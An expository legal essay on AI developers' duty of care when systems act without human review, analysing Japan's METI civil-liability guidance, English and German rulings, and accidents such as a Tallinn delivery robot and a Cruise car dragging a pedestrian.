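# The developer's duty of care in designing AI that acts without human review

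## What the duty is and where it comes from

A duty of care is the legal duty to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm to others. Drivers owe it to pedestrians, and surgeons owe it to patients. Developers of artificial intelligence can owe it to the people their systems injure, and it matters a great deal when an AI's output takes effect before anyone has reviewed it, because no one can catch a mistake in time. A court deciding who was careless then has to look at the people who built, tested and updated the system, whose part of the duty is the duty of care in design.

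At about six in the evening on 26 October 2026, a Starship Technologies delivery robot drove onto a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn, Estonia, on a red light. A bus driver braked sharply but still hit the robot, and standing passengers fell. *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) reports nine people hurt; Tallinn Transport's figure was "up to nine", according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. Starship blamed the robot's misreading of the signal on the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up. It then routed its robots away from the junction while it investigated.

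Perhaps the developers should have tested the signal reader at night, next to lit advertising, or designed the robot to wait or call for a person whenever its reading of a light was doubtful. The rerouting shows that at least one remedy was easy to carry out, but it came after the accident, and a court has to ask what a careful developer would have foreseen and done beforehand. For Tallinn, the answer depends on facts that mostly Starship holds, such as what it had tested and what it knew about the junction.

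The fullest statement of what a developer owes in such a case is the *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). An Estonian court would not apply Japanese law, but the guidance builds on negligence and product liability, which most legal systems have in some form.

### Negligence

Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness. It is part of tort law, which covers wrongs that do not depend on a contract between the parties. In the United States, a claimant must show that, more likely than not, the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused an injury that the law compensates, as Choi explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024). Article 709 of Japan's Civil Code has similar requirements but divides them differently. Under it, negligence means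 failing to avoid foreseeable damage, and the claimant must also prove the infringement of a protected interest (such as bodily integrity or property), the damage, and the causal link.

Parties seldom dispute that a duty exists. American judges mostly treat it as a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks. Choi thinks, however, that some judges might find no duty towards distant victims of a free AI service if nobody could have had them in mind when it was released.

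Choi gives little weight to the defence that nobody could have predicted exactly what a model would do. The exact manner of the injury is unimportant if the developer should have foreseen harm of that general kind, and a developer who releases an unpredictable system without proper controls is likely to be held responsible. For example, a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone in Santa Monica in January 2026, an accident that American investigators describe in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, noted that it happened during school drop-off hours, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Any engineer could have predicted that a child might step into the road in such a place, though not which child. Whether Waymo did enough about that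 risk is a separate question, and the investigators' published findings are preliminary.

Whether the developer took enough care is the separate question of breach. The care required depends on the danger. METI considers the size of the risk, the gravity of the interests at stake, and the attention expected of a reasonable person in the same occupation or position. Suppose that two systems each make one wrong decision in ten thousand. One sorts parcels and occasionally sends one to the wrong depot, while the other decides when a robot may cross a road. A developer can reasonably accept that error rate for the parcels but may be careless to accept it for the crossings. The developer also has to consider how many copies are in use. At that rate, a fleet of 250 robots making a total of 5,000 crossings a day would cross wrongly about every other day, although any single robot would do so less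 than once a year.

In Choi's account, the standard of care is objective. A hobbyist and a paid expert must know the same things about building models, and ignorance of a commonly used technique is no excuse. Following industry practice is not enough if the whole industry lags behind, but developers need not adopt research that is not yet well established. Choi doubts that this standard suits AI well, because long efforts to define "reasonable" software development have produced sharp divisions and little evidence that one method is safer than another. He suggests that courts might borrow the test they use for doctors and lawyers, who are liable when they depart from an established custom of their profession. A young industry's customs may be poor, but Choi answers that obviously unacceptable practices would still lead to liability, and that experts would have to state in open court what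 the custom is.

Causation has a factual side, whether the injury would have happened anyway, and a legal side, whether the link is too remote to hold the defendant responsible. The factual side is often easy when a machine acts alone, but gets harder when the developer argues that the missing precaution would not have helped. The legal side depends largely on whether a person's judgement came between the output and the harm. METI cites a 2018 decision of the Fukushima District Court about a motorist who followed a car navigation system onto a narrow, overgrown road and scratched the car. The motorist lost because a driver who can see the road should rely on his or her own judgement of it. Makers of assistive AI, whose output a person is supposed to judge before acting, can often rely on this reasoning. It fails for substitutive AI, which developers supply to replace human judgement, because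 no person assesses the output before it takes effect. Choi also finds the argument that the model is itself an independent actor which breaks the chain of causation "much less persuasive".

Finally, a negligence claim requires actual damage. If a robot crosses on red fifty times without causing harm, nobody has a negligence claim. Physical injury and property damage count everywhere, but American courts often reject claims for lost profits alone.

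### Product liability

Product liability depends on whether the product was defective. Under Japan's Product Liability Act, a manufacturer pays for harm to life, body or property caused by a defect in its product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety it should normally have. The victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless, so lawyers call this strict liability.

Defects come in three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design or specifications. METI gives the example of a bag that reaches a shop with a piece of cutter blade in it. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself that arises because the makers gave safety too little thought. A warning defect is a failure to give people the information they need to avoid a danger that the makers cannot remove from a useful product.

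With AI, most of the argument is about design. Manufacturers copy software whole, so it is hard to imagine one faulty copy among good ones. An accident in San Francisco in October 2023 illustrates this. A hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the next lane, where, as Shepardson reported, a driverless car from the General Motors company Cruise hit her again. The car failed to detect that she was pinned underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, according to Anchorage Daily News (2023). Cruise told the regulator in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* that the software was supposed to choose a response after any collision, and that in many cases the response was to pull over out of traffic. Pulling over was the wrong choice here. The recall covered 950 units, all with the same subsystem as this car.

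Japanese product liability has two limits that matter for AI. First, it applies only to movable things, which include a delivery robot but not AI sold as pure software, so someone harmed by pure software has to prove negligence. (The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive does count software as a product.) Second, a manufacturer is not liable if the scientific or technical knowledge available in society at the time of delivery, regardless of what the company itself knew, did not allow anyone to recognise the defect. No Japanese court has yet accepted this defence, but METI thinks AI might provide the first case because the technology involves so much uncertainty.

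Negligence and product liability differ less in practice than their labels suggest, at least on design. Choi argues that American product liability has drifted back to notions of reasonableness, and that much of what remains is the fiction that a thing can be at fault independently of its makers. In its discussion of a warehouse robot, METI similarly reads the Product Liability Act as requiring the manufacturer to take the design and warning measures needed for the robot to steer itself safely. This is close to what METI asks of software developers under negligence. A victim still has to prove different things under each route, but both require someone to work out what a good enough design would have been.

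### The METI guidance

Japan's policy is to deal with AI through existing law and voluntary guidelines, and to add binding rules only where it cannot expect businesses to act on their own. That leaves much to the courts, which have decided few cases. In its announcement of 9 April 2026, METI said this uncertainty had made companies hesitate to develop or introduce AI. It had convened a study group of legal and technical experts under Otsuka Tadashi, a law professor at Waseda University, and taken public comments on a draft for about a month.

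The guidance interprets existing law and creates no new rules, so it is best read as a careful forecast by experts of how Japanese judges would reason. METI warns that the courts, which have the final say, may not adopt its views. Shirane and Yasuda (2026), in *METI Publishes "Guidelines on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability"*, a commentary from the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, conclude that companies will have to wait for case law to learn how much care a given situation requires.

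The study group worked with simple, fictitious cases and concentrated on harm to third parties, leaving losses between contracting companies mostly to their contracts. It did not discuss open-source AI or chains in which the developer, the provider and the business user are three separate companies. The second omission is serious because many AI services run on a model that another company built.

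The developer builds the AI and, under METI's definition, also maintains and improves it after release. The provider puts the AI into a product, service or business process and supplies it to others. The business user uses the AI in its own work. One company can hold more than one role. METI's warehouse-robot maker is both developer and provider, and an inspection firm that builds purchased AI into its own equipment is both provider and business user.

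### The duty of care in design

For substitutive AI, METI assumes that no person makes a final judgement and that the output may injure someone directly. It asks the same basic questions as for assistive AI, whether the developer took the necessary design measures and explained what it needed to, but sets a higher standard. The developer or provider should take "reasonably possible design measures and updates" to secure and maintain the necessary standard of accuracy and safety. The duty to maintain that standard continues after delivery.

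METI then gives two examples of what a court may examine. One is whether the developers improved accuracy and safety "to a reasonably feasible extent during development". A developer therefore cannot stop at the first tolerable version, but does not have to eliminate every error. The other is whether "reasonable safeguards have been considered assuming that undesirable outputs may occur". An undesirable output is one that could injure someone or infringe their rights, whether or not the software has a bug. The developer should expect some of these even after good work on accuracy, and design for them. A developer could consider a safeguard and still leave it out, and the provisional English translation does not specify when that would be acceptable. Presumably the developer would need good reasons. Because these are only examples, a court could also look at other matters.

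Suppose an inspection contractor uses an AI to screen X-ray images of bags and sends doubtful images to human reviewers. This is more precise than purely manual inspection and takes about half the time. In the fourth year, the AI misses a two-centimetre blade behind a component of a bag, and a consumer gets hurt. METI would ask whether the AI's developer had improved precision as far as feasible, tested in conditions close to real use, identified which objects are hard to detect (by size, position or material), worked out where people should stay involved, and corrected faults that users reported. METI thinks the developer is unlikely to be liable to the consumer if the AI performed as well as a reasonable human inspector and met the terms of the contract. The duty concerns the developer's conduct, so an injury can occur without a breach. The consumer would still have a product liability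 claim against the company that sold the bag.

Part of that reasoning is open to challenge because the injured consumer never saw the contract between the developer and the inspection firm. It is hard to see why a modest promise between two companies should reduce what the developer owes to a stranger. METI keeps the human inspector as the benchmark, which suggests that the contract fills in detail without lowering the standard of care, but METI does not say so outright.

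The developer also has a duty to explain to business users the AI's limits, its main risks, the dangers it cannot handle alone, and the situations where people should stay involved. An explanation helps only those who can act on it. If Starship's engineers had known that lit advertisements confused the signal reader, they could have warned whoever planned the routes to avoid that junction, but the bus passengers could not have acted on such a warning. Where nobody checks individual outputs, an explanation can improve the set-up around the AI but cannot replace a sound design.

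The business user has a duty to look after that set-up. METI derives this duty from Japanese Supreme Court decisions on cash machines, which looked at how a bank had installed and managed its whole withdrawal system. A business user has to assess whether the task suits automation and whether the AI is good enough for it, add people or other systems where the AI is not good enough, and keep watching for a loss of accuracy. It does not have to find and correct every wrong output. A user who has done all this is probably not negligent, so an injured person who wants to prove negligence would have to prove it against the developer.

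### What following voluntary guidelines is worth

Developers who want to know in advance what counts as reasonable can consult Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, which the government revised to version 1.2 in March 2026. The government recommends that companies analyse the risks of their AI, set up a system to manage those risks, and revise it as problems emerge. The guidelines are voluntary, and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) states that following or ignoring them does not determine whether a company was negligent.

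They can still help a defence. If a developer examined its risks along these lines and an unusual danger appeared anyway, that work is evidence that the danger was not foreseeable. A court is also less likely to find a breach if the developer took practical measures in proportion to the risks it expected. According to Choi, American law treats technical standards in much the same way. Compliance can be persuasive evidence of reasonable care, but it does not automatically prove it.

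The Guidelines help less with defects than with negligence because, when METI wrote, they did not deal in any detail with products such as robots. General principles also leave open how well a system must perform. Choi makes this criticism of the American counterpart, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, which names broad values such as safety and fairness but leaves metrics and thresholds to "human judgment". A developer can follow such advice faithfully and still not know whether one misread signal in ten thousand is good enough.

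## When an AI may act without a human check

Before applying METI's higher standard for substitutive AI, a court has to decide whether the AI was fit to act without a human check, and how the developer labeled the AI does not settle that question.

### Two ways of using AI

METI calls AI assistive when a business uses it only to support a decision and leaves the final judgement or action to a person. It thinks most AI now in use is assistive. It calls AI substitutive when the supplier assumes it will take over all or part of a human judgement or action and expects users to rely on its decisions. The same model can be either. For example, software that reads X-ray images of bags is assistive if an inspector looks at every image, and substitutive if the bags it passes go straight to the shop.

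Some AI is suitable only for assisting people. The law may require a person to make the final decision, or a person may have to assess the risk that the output infringes other people's rights. An AI may also lack the functions it would need to replace a person's judgement. METI gives the example of an AI that plans lorry routes from maps, traffic data and delivery times. It may plan better than any dispatcher, but it does not detect the width or surface of the road in front of the lorry, so it cannot replace the driver's judgement that the lorry will fit.

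### METI's two conditions

For AI outside those groups, METI sets two conditions: necessity, and sufficient accuracy and safety. Necessity means that leaving the judgement to the AI brings benefits that would be hard to achieve with a person involved. For example, there may be more cases than people can handle, or a decision may be needed too quickly or in a place people cannot easily reach. If people could just as well examine and correct the output, they may have a duty to do so.

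METI does not say whether saving on wages would be enough of a benefit. Almost all automation saves labour, so if a court accepted this, the condition would exclude very little. A footnote suggests a stricter reading. Under it, efficiency gains can count in an AI's favour when its accuracy is hard to compare with a person's, but not when the AI might seriously harm someone's life or health.

The AI must be as accurate and safe as society expects, which METI judges mainly by comparison with a reasonable person doing the same task. An AI that matches a person in only part of a process, or only under certain conditions, can still qualify if people or other systems cover the rest and the whole process reaches the human level.

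Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let software find people guilty of fraud without a member of staff reviewing the case. The system should not have been allowed to act without that review. Most of those findings turned out to be wrong, and people the agency had accused sued the state and companies that had worked on the system. The agency could have argued that automation was necessary because it handled more claims than its staff could read closely, but it had no comparable argument that the software was accurate. Fraud depends on what a claimant knew and intended, and a discrepancy between two records does not establish either.

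The Michigan case also shows an awkward feature of METI's scheme, which generally treats AI that does not meet the conditions as assistive. This makes sense for the user, because an agency that runs an unfit system without review has failed to supply the human judgement the system needed. It makes less sense for the developer, because developers of assistive AI owe a lower duty of care. A company that sold an inaccurate system as a replacement for staff could argue that the staff should have checked it because it was so inaccurate.

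A court has good grounds to reject that argument. A company that sells AI as a replacement for staff has hardly explained to its customers that staff must check the output. METI also accepts that developers of assistive AI owe a duty of care in design when users cannot easily foresee the risks or control the output. It seems better to use the two conditions to decide when a user may stop checking, and the purpose for which the developer supplied the AI to decide how carefully the developer had to build it. METI expects more of a developer when there is no human judgement. Although METI does not say so, that reason applies at least as strongly when the AI is not good enough.

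### The cash-machine rulings

If a bank clerk pays a thief, a court can ask whether the clerk checked the papers properly, but there is no clerk's care to examine if a machine made the payment. Japan's Supreme Court faced this problem in two cases under Article 478 of the Civil Code, which protects someone who pays the wrong person in good faith and without negligence.

In the 1993 case, as METI summarises it, someone without authority had withdrawn money with a genuine card and the correct PIN. The bank relied on a clause in its terms excluding liability. The court upheld the clause but said it would not apply in exceptional circumstances on the bank's side, such as poor management of the PIN. The depositor's best argument was that the card's magnetic stripe contained the PIN, which a person could decode with a commercially available card reader. The court replied that decoding it took a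 fair amount of computer knowledge and skill, so the system was not insecure enough to invalidate the clause.

In 2003 the court said that, to be free of negligence, the bank had to take care to eliminate unauthorised withdrawals as far as possible in managing its whole withdrawal system. That included telling depositors expressly that withdrawals by machine were possible, because a depositor who does not know that a machine will accept a passbook has less reason to guard it. In 2006 the Tokyo High Court applied the same approach to internet banking transfers.

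METI argues from these cases that a court should look at how the business user of substitutive AI set up and ran the whole process. No person judged the individual payment, so the court assessed the bank's care in installing and running the withdrawal system. Substitutive AI also processes cases without a final human judgement. METI's argument requires the AI to be accurate and safe enough to rely on, because the court assumed that the withdrawal system was reasonably secure and would not have reasoned this way about one that paid anyone who asked.

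The analogy is weak in one respect, because a cash machine follows fixed rules. It checks that the card is genuine and that the PIN matches, and if a thief has both, it applies its rules correctly and still pays the wrong person. The error comes from events outside the machine, most of which the bank can list in advance. Developers train a learned model on examples instead of writing its rules, and it may misread an ordinary input for reasons nobody can state beforehand. Its accuracy may also change when the developer updates it.

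If anything, this difference strengthens the idea of judging care by the whole system, because a court that cannot inspect a learned rule and call it careless can still inspect what the developer trained the model on and how the developer tested it. Mandagere (2026) reports a similar view in *You could be liable for not using AI*, a barrister's summary of an expert statement on English law. According to the summary, where software has developed through machine learning in ways unknown even to its developers, the focus is likely to be on the data they gave it to learn from and on their testing of its outputs.

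The bank's excuse in the 1993 case applies less well to AI developers. On METI's reading, the bank escaped liability because it was exceptional for a thief to hold both the card and the PIN. A developer whose tests show one wrong decision in ten thousand cannot call the next one exceptional, since it knows to expect more at about that rate. The bank's depositors also had a contract with it and lost money, which a bank can pay back, whereas a pedestrian harmed by an AI's decision has agreed to nothing and may be permanently injured.

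The defendants in these cases were banks that operated the machines, and the rulings did not concern the manufacturers. The rulings support METI's account of the business user fairly directly, but for developers METI relies on the ordinary approach to negligence.

### Why the driver's judgement mattered

The Fukushima car-navigation ruling of 2018 shows how much changes when a person can check the system's output. According to METI, the court denied a causal link between the route guidance and the scratched car partly because the driver had a better view of the road. It gave three other reasons. No navigation system could supply accurate, up-to-the-minute information on the condition of every road in the country. The screen and the manual both told drivers to follow actual road conditions. The official map showed the road as passable for light vehicles, so the system had not directed the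 car onto a road recorded as closed to cars.

Most of this reasoning no longer applies when there is no driver, as when the same guidance steers a delivery robot. Nobody on the spot is better placed to judge the road, and nobody reads the warning on the screen. No map is up to date everywhere, but that is now a reason for the developer to give the robot sensors and a way of stopping. Only the point about the official map still helps the developer, as evidence that it used a respectable source.

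English law may treat a driver's poor judgement less severely. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) gives an example from the same expert statement, in which a person asks an AI to plan a drive, takes the proposed route despite knowing that it has significant hazards another route would avoid, and suffers harm. A court would probably reduce the damages for contributory negligence, the victim's own share of the fault. That defence can never defeat a claim completely, whereas the Fukushima motorist recovered nothing. However, the example assumes that the driver has a good claim, and an English court might well decide that the supplier of an ordinary route planner had not been careless.

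### Autonomy in English law

That statement comes from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of barristers, other lawyers and academics led by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. The Taskforce published it on 7 July 2026 as *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. It does not bind any court, but courts have widely cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities, according to Whittaker in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*. Whittaker was a member of the expert group that advised on the AI statement.

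The Taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that a developer, a deployer or both would be liable for harm an AI causes when acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* takes this to mean that the more an AI can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. Liability would depend largely on the AI's capabilities, limitations and level of autonomy, and on the supervision it had or should have had.

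Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains the reasoning, which concerns legal causation, by contrast with misuse. A knife manufacturer knows that some people will stab others, but is not generally liable when someone does, because the criminal's independent decision breaks the chain of causation. When an AI acts on its own, no independent person has made a decision. Even if the AI is said to have made one, a court cannot hold it liable. Mandagere reports that the Taskforce compares an autonomous AI to a child. Courts do not usually treat a child's act, even a deliberate one, as breaking the chain, and an adult who carelessly created the danger remains responsible for it.

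The comparison removes one defence, but the victim still has to show that somebody was careless. Mandagere notes that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found it difficult to predict how the system would fail. This is hard to reconcile with the Taskforce's phrase "acts of the kind in question", which fits the more usual rule that a developer need foresee only the general kind of harm. Without that rule, developers would have a stronger defence the less predictable their systems were.

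The Taskforce also leaves open whether the developer or the deployer pays. Freshfields reports that careless users and developers of narrowly targeted applications are more likely to be liable than developers of general-purpose models, whose customers may use the models in unforeseeable or poorly tested ways. Mandagere explains that a hospital trust that uses another company's diagnostic AI on its patients cannot escape liability by blaming the developer for a defect, because diagnosis is part of the care the trust has undertaken to provide.

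The Taskforce treats autonomy as a matter of degree, while METI divides systems into two categories. The Taskforce's approach avoids forcing every system into one of two categories, but it gives developers less guidance in advance. Both bodies agree that a lack of supervision can itself be the fault. The Taskforce includes supervision that someone "should have" exercised, so its approach covers both the Michigan case and the delivery robot.

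### Checks that exist only on paper

In many systems, the reviewer approves everything. METI discusses a carrier that told its drivers to follow an AI's routes as a rule, but to check the road and turn aside if it was unsafe. When the AI proposed a bad, narrow road, one driver hesitated but drove on because of the tight schedule and the penalties for delay. The lorry ran off the road and damaged a customer's goods. Following an AI does not lower the care that a driver owes, and METI thinks this driver was probably negligent, since a driver can generally see that a narrow road is dangerous for a large vehicle. The carrier would then be liable as the employer.

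The schedule deserves more weight than the driver's hesitation. A reviewer who must approve 1,200 outputs in a six-hour shift has 18 seconds for each, so whoever set the quota has largely decided how good the review will be. METI recognises this in a stronger version of the case, in which the carrier's employees who ordered drivers always to follow the AI might themselves be at fault. A quota that leaves no time for judgement has much the same effect as that order.

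In either version the developer probably escapes liability, because it had told the carrier that drivers must check the road and because a driver can see that a road is narrow. The position changes when the reviewer cannot see the error. The Taskforce's example is an AI that interprets medical scans. According to Mandagere, its developer may owe a duty if it knew or should have known that errors were likely, that human radiologists would find them hard to detect, and that they would cause harm. The Taskforce cites *Hollis v Dow Corning*, a 1995 Canadian case about how responsibility divides between a doctor and the supplier of a medical product. Mandagere's test seems right, because a radiologist's sign-off protects a patient only against mistakes that a radiologist can find.

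A related problem arises when a developer sells a tool as assistive but its users don't check the output. In another of METI's cases, a lawyer asks an AI service to analyse a dispute. The AI cites several court decisions that do not exist, and most of the real ones do not support the client. The lawyer trusts the analysis because it matches their own view, and doesn't look up the decisions, which would have taken minutes. The lawyer then rules out a settlement and loses. METI places this among the cases where the user can readily control the output, and finds it hard to imagine that the developer's liability would become an issue.

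That answer is sound for an isolated lapse but less convincing if the developer knows that most customers never look anything up. Japanese courts have sometimes held suppliers responsible for what their customers predictably did. In 2001 the Supreme Court found a company liable for leasing karaoke equipment without checking that its customer had signed or applied for a copyright licence, when infringement was highly probable otherwise. METI says that a company which knew its route planner had a strong tendency to direct drivers onto dangerous roads would breach its duty of care in design, even though a planner is assistive. By the same reasoning, a developer that can see from its usage records that customers approve outputs within a second has evidence that the human check is missing. It should then either ensure that customers actually review the outputs or design the product for use without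 review.

At least one member of METI's study group thought it important to consider whether an AI's being especially accurate should change what its users have to do. If it should, relying on such an AI could become reasonable, and the developer would lose the protection it now has from the user's duty to check.

### The reader who could have verified the answer

The Regional Court of Munich faced a version of this argument in LG München I (2026), a judgment of 28 May 2026 about the summaries that Google's AI writes above its search results. When someone typed the name of a Munich publishing house, Google suggested the German word for "scam" to complete the search. The AI's summary then began by affirming that the publisher was known for dubious practices, listed the typical tricks, and advised readers what to do. The AI had confused the publisher with other companies, a connection that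 none of the linked pages made.

Google argued that sensible users knew not to trust AI blindly and could check the links shown with the summary. The court accepted that users could check but held that this did not excuse the statement. German courts already apply this rule to newspapers, whose readers may see only the front page. The summary was complete in itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to look further. The court added that if everyone had to treat the summaries as unreliable and open every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

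This last point applies well beyond search engines. A supplier that sells a product as a way to avoid checking has little ground to complain when people do not check. Readers also have little incentive to check, because they lose little by believing a false summary. The publisher loses customers but has no way to make thousands of strangers open the links.

The Munich court also relied on something close to METI's necessity condition. Germany's highest civil court had not required search engines to check pages in advance, partly because nobody could use the internet sensibly without them. The Munich court found that people can manage without AI summaries, since ordinary search results already make the mass of data usable. Google could also have compared its summary with the pages behind it, but did not, even after the publisher complained.

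The judgment is limited authority on the duty of care, however, because the court did not decide whether Google's engineers had been careless. The publisher asked for an injunction, which German law grants without proof of fault, and the court granted it in interim proceedings. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google is set to appeal, and The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the company still maintains that people can "dig deeper and verify".

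Another German court soon took a different view of what users understand. On 1 June, the court in LG Berlin II (2026) rejected a perfume company's trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI-generated content about imitations of its scents. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the judges thought that users recognise such summaries as drawn from other people's websites, and that the operator merely provides the technical framework. The conflict is partly due to the different claims, because the trademark claim depended on whether the summary was Google's own commercial communication. But the courts also disagree about how ordinary readers understand an AI's answer, and a higher court will probably have to settle that. The Berlin reasoning would be hard to apply to the Munich facts, because readers cannot trace a claim to other websites if none of them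 made it.

### Should a human check always be required?

Human checks easily weaken over time, so one could argue that the law should require a real one for every decision. A person may notice what the AI missed, can ask the people affected for their side, and can answer for the decision afterwards. All of this would have helped the people Michigan accused.

Whether review reduces errors, though, depends on three quantities. Let *e* be the share of outputs that the AI gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrules. After review, the share of wrong results is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*. Review therefore reduces errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*. The table applies this formula to 100,000 outputs and a reviewer who corrects 60% of the AI's errors. The figures are invented to show the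 arithmetic.

| AI's error rate | Correct outputs wrongly overruled | Errors without review | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 10,000 | 4,900 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 100 | 1,039 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 100 | 50 |

The same reviewer who halves the errors of a poor AI increases those of a very good one about tenfold, correcting 60 mistakes but introducing 999 new ones. A rule that always required a person who can overrule the AI would therefore help most where the AI is weak, and METI would already not allow a weak AI to run unchecked.

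Some errors do far more harm than others, so the number of errors alone can't settle whether review is worthwhile. In the middle row, review is still worthwhile if an error that the reviewer corrects would have done more than about 17 times as much harm as a needless overruling. Bag screening easily meets this condition, since opening a safe bag wastes a minute and a missed blade can cut someone. Fraud findings may meet it too, since a false accusation can take away a family's income, while a missed fraud costs the state some money. The case for review therefore remains strong in many high-stakes settings, even with an accurate AI. But it depends on how well reviewers actually perform, and a developer that relies on review as a protection should measure that performance with the people who will do the work, at the speed they will do it.

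In some settings, no useful human check is possible. A person cannot approve each braking decision of a car, and a robot that stopped halfway across a road to wait for approval would create a new danger. A rule requiring human review of every action would ban these systems even if they injured fewer people than human drivers do. It could also conflict with other duties. The Taskforce warns that professionals may be liable for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have used it. Mandagere cites the Taskforce's example of a solicitor who fails to advise a client to consider an AI tool for reviewing a large volume of documents. If a lawyer had to read every document anyway, the client would have little reason to pay for the tool.

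METI's conditions are a better starting point than a universal rule because they make the need for human review depend on what a reviewer could add. They also allow partial review, in which the AI settles the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to people. This works only if the AI can tell which cases are doubtful. Michigan's software could have sent each suspected case of fraud to a staff member to decide, and the agency would still have avoided searching the records by hand.

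## How accurate and safe the AI has to be, and how that is shown

Someone has to show that an AI is accurate and safe enough to act without human review. METI's benchmark is a reasonable person doing the same work, a standard taken from negligence law. The AI meets it if its work is at least as good as that person's, or if it controls the risk of injury adequately compared with that person. A court is also more likely to accept a system that meets its industry's safety rules or is already in wide use.

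### Which person, doing which task

For its example of bag inspection, METI looks to a 2014 decision of the Tokyo District Court. A company had asked the owner of an X-ray machine to check bags and other goods for metal. Their oral agreement set no level of accuracy, and an employee did the work by watching a screen. When the company sued over the results, the court held that the inspecting firm had to be as precise as a person of average attentiveness, who would typically find most of the objects that such an inspection can detect. The firm had not promised to find every piece of metal. METI's fictitious AI finds about 98% of objects a millimetre or larger under specific conditions, which METI thinks exceeds the court's standard.

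This is a low benchmark. Someone in METI's study group warned against generalising from it, because the inspection firm was responsible only for the work its customer had ordered.

How safe a driving AI has to be depends heavily on which person it is compared with. The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, so an AI can beat it partly because it is never drunk. But a court hearing a negligence claim compares a motorist with a careful driver, and showing that plenty of others drive as badly is no defence. METI also refers to a reasonable person, so a developer that shows only that its AI does better than people do on average has proved somewhat less than METI requires.

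The developer has to define the task with the same care. An inspector looking for metal may also notice a torn lining or a label from the wrong batch, even if the job description doesn't mention them. An AI trained to find metal will miss both. If the developer compares the AI with the inspector only on detecting metal, the AI can score higher even though the customer loses the inspector's other checks.

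There is also a choice between judging the AI alone and judging the whole process around it, as METI allows. To see the difference, suppose that 100 bags in a large batch contain metal, and that inspectors working alone find 95 of them. An AI that had to decide every case would find 92. If it decides only the clear cases, it might correctly stop 80 bags, wrongly pass 2, and refer 18 to people, who find the metal in 17. The combined process finds 97, more than either the AI or the inspectors alone. (These figures are invented.)

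Judging the whole process makes sense for the firm that runs the inspection, because a missed blade can injure a consumer whether the AI or a reviewer missed it. It is less straightforward for the developer, which does not hire the reviewers. The developer can fairly rely on them only if it explained what they would have to do and the AI reliably refers the hard images. In the example, the AI passed two bags without referring them, so even perfect reviewers could not have caught them.

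### A benchmark that can move

METI expects people to be the standard of comparison for AI only for the time being. As AI spreads through a field and society comes to expect its higher accuracy, reliable systems of the same type may become the standard. A developer whose AI is only as good as a careful person could then fall short. METI adds that business users may then have a duty to choose the better product when several are available.

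There are good reasons to raise the benchmark as rival products improve. If an AI misses blades that every rival product finds, its developer could have prevented any resulting injury by using known methods. A rising benchmark also keeps pressure on developers to improve their AI at tasks that people do badly.

The objection to judging an AI against its competitors is that the market leader could set the standard for everyone else. Suppose one company's cars crash a third as often as human drivers. A newcomer whose cars crash half as often as human drivers might then count as careless, even though replacing human drivers with its cars would prevent injuries. METI's wording reduces this problem, because one outstanding product does not create a general expectation. But METI does not say how common the better systems have to be, so a developer starting a four-year project has to guess what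 standard will apply.

Some work, such as sorting a million messages an hour, has no good human comparison. In such cases, METI lets efficiency count in the AI's favour if the benefits exceed the risks, measured by the probability and gravity of harm. It makes an exception for threats to life or health, though in its warehouse robot example it might still give the benefits a supplementary role if the added danger was minimal.

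The exception seems right, because the people who gain from efficiency are usually not the people who get hurt. A company cannot sensibly weigh the wages it saves against a stranger's injury. But the exception leaves a gap for AI that could injure people and that nobody can compare with a human worker. For such AI, METI offers little beyond compliance with safety regulations as supporting evidence.

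### Less harm overall, or no avoidable accident

A developer and a victim can agree on all the facts about a system and still disagree about whether it was safe enough. The developer will prefer an overall test, under which a court asks whether the system causes less harm than people doing the same work. The victim will prefer a case-by-case test, under which the court asks whether a careful person would have avoided this particular accident. METI finds support for both tests in Japanese writing on driverless cars.

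Suppose human drivers in a city injure 1,000 people a year, and a driverless fleet doing all the same driving would injure 500. A careful driver could not have prevented 440 of those injuries either, but almost any driver would have prevented the other 60. In one of these, for example, the car drove through a red light because it misread an advertisement, and in another it pulled over with someone trapped underneath. The fleet is safe under the overall test, so none of the 500 can complain of how it drove, whereas the case-by-case test allows those 60 to complain.

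The best argument for the overall test is that it counts the 500 people who were not hurt. A developer chooses one design for every car, and that design both prevents those injuries and causes the 60 strange accidents, so it seems fair to judge it by its total effect. Fixing the strange accidents might also cause others. For example, a car that brakes at the faintest sign of an obstacle will get hit from behind more often. A court that looks at one accident at a time easily overlooks the total effect, because it hears from the injured person and never from the people who were spared, who do not know who they are. The overall test also gives the developer something to measure before release, whereas nobody can list every situation that a careful person would have handled.

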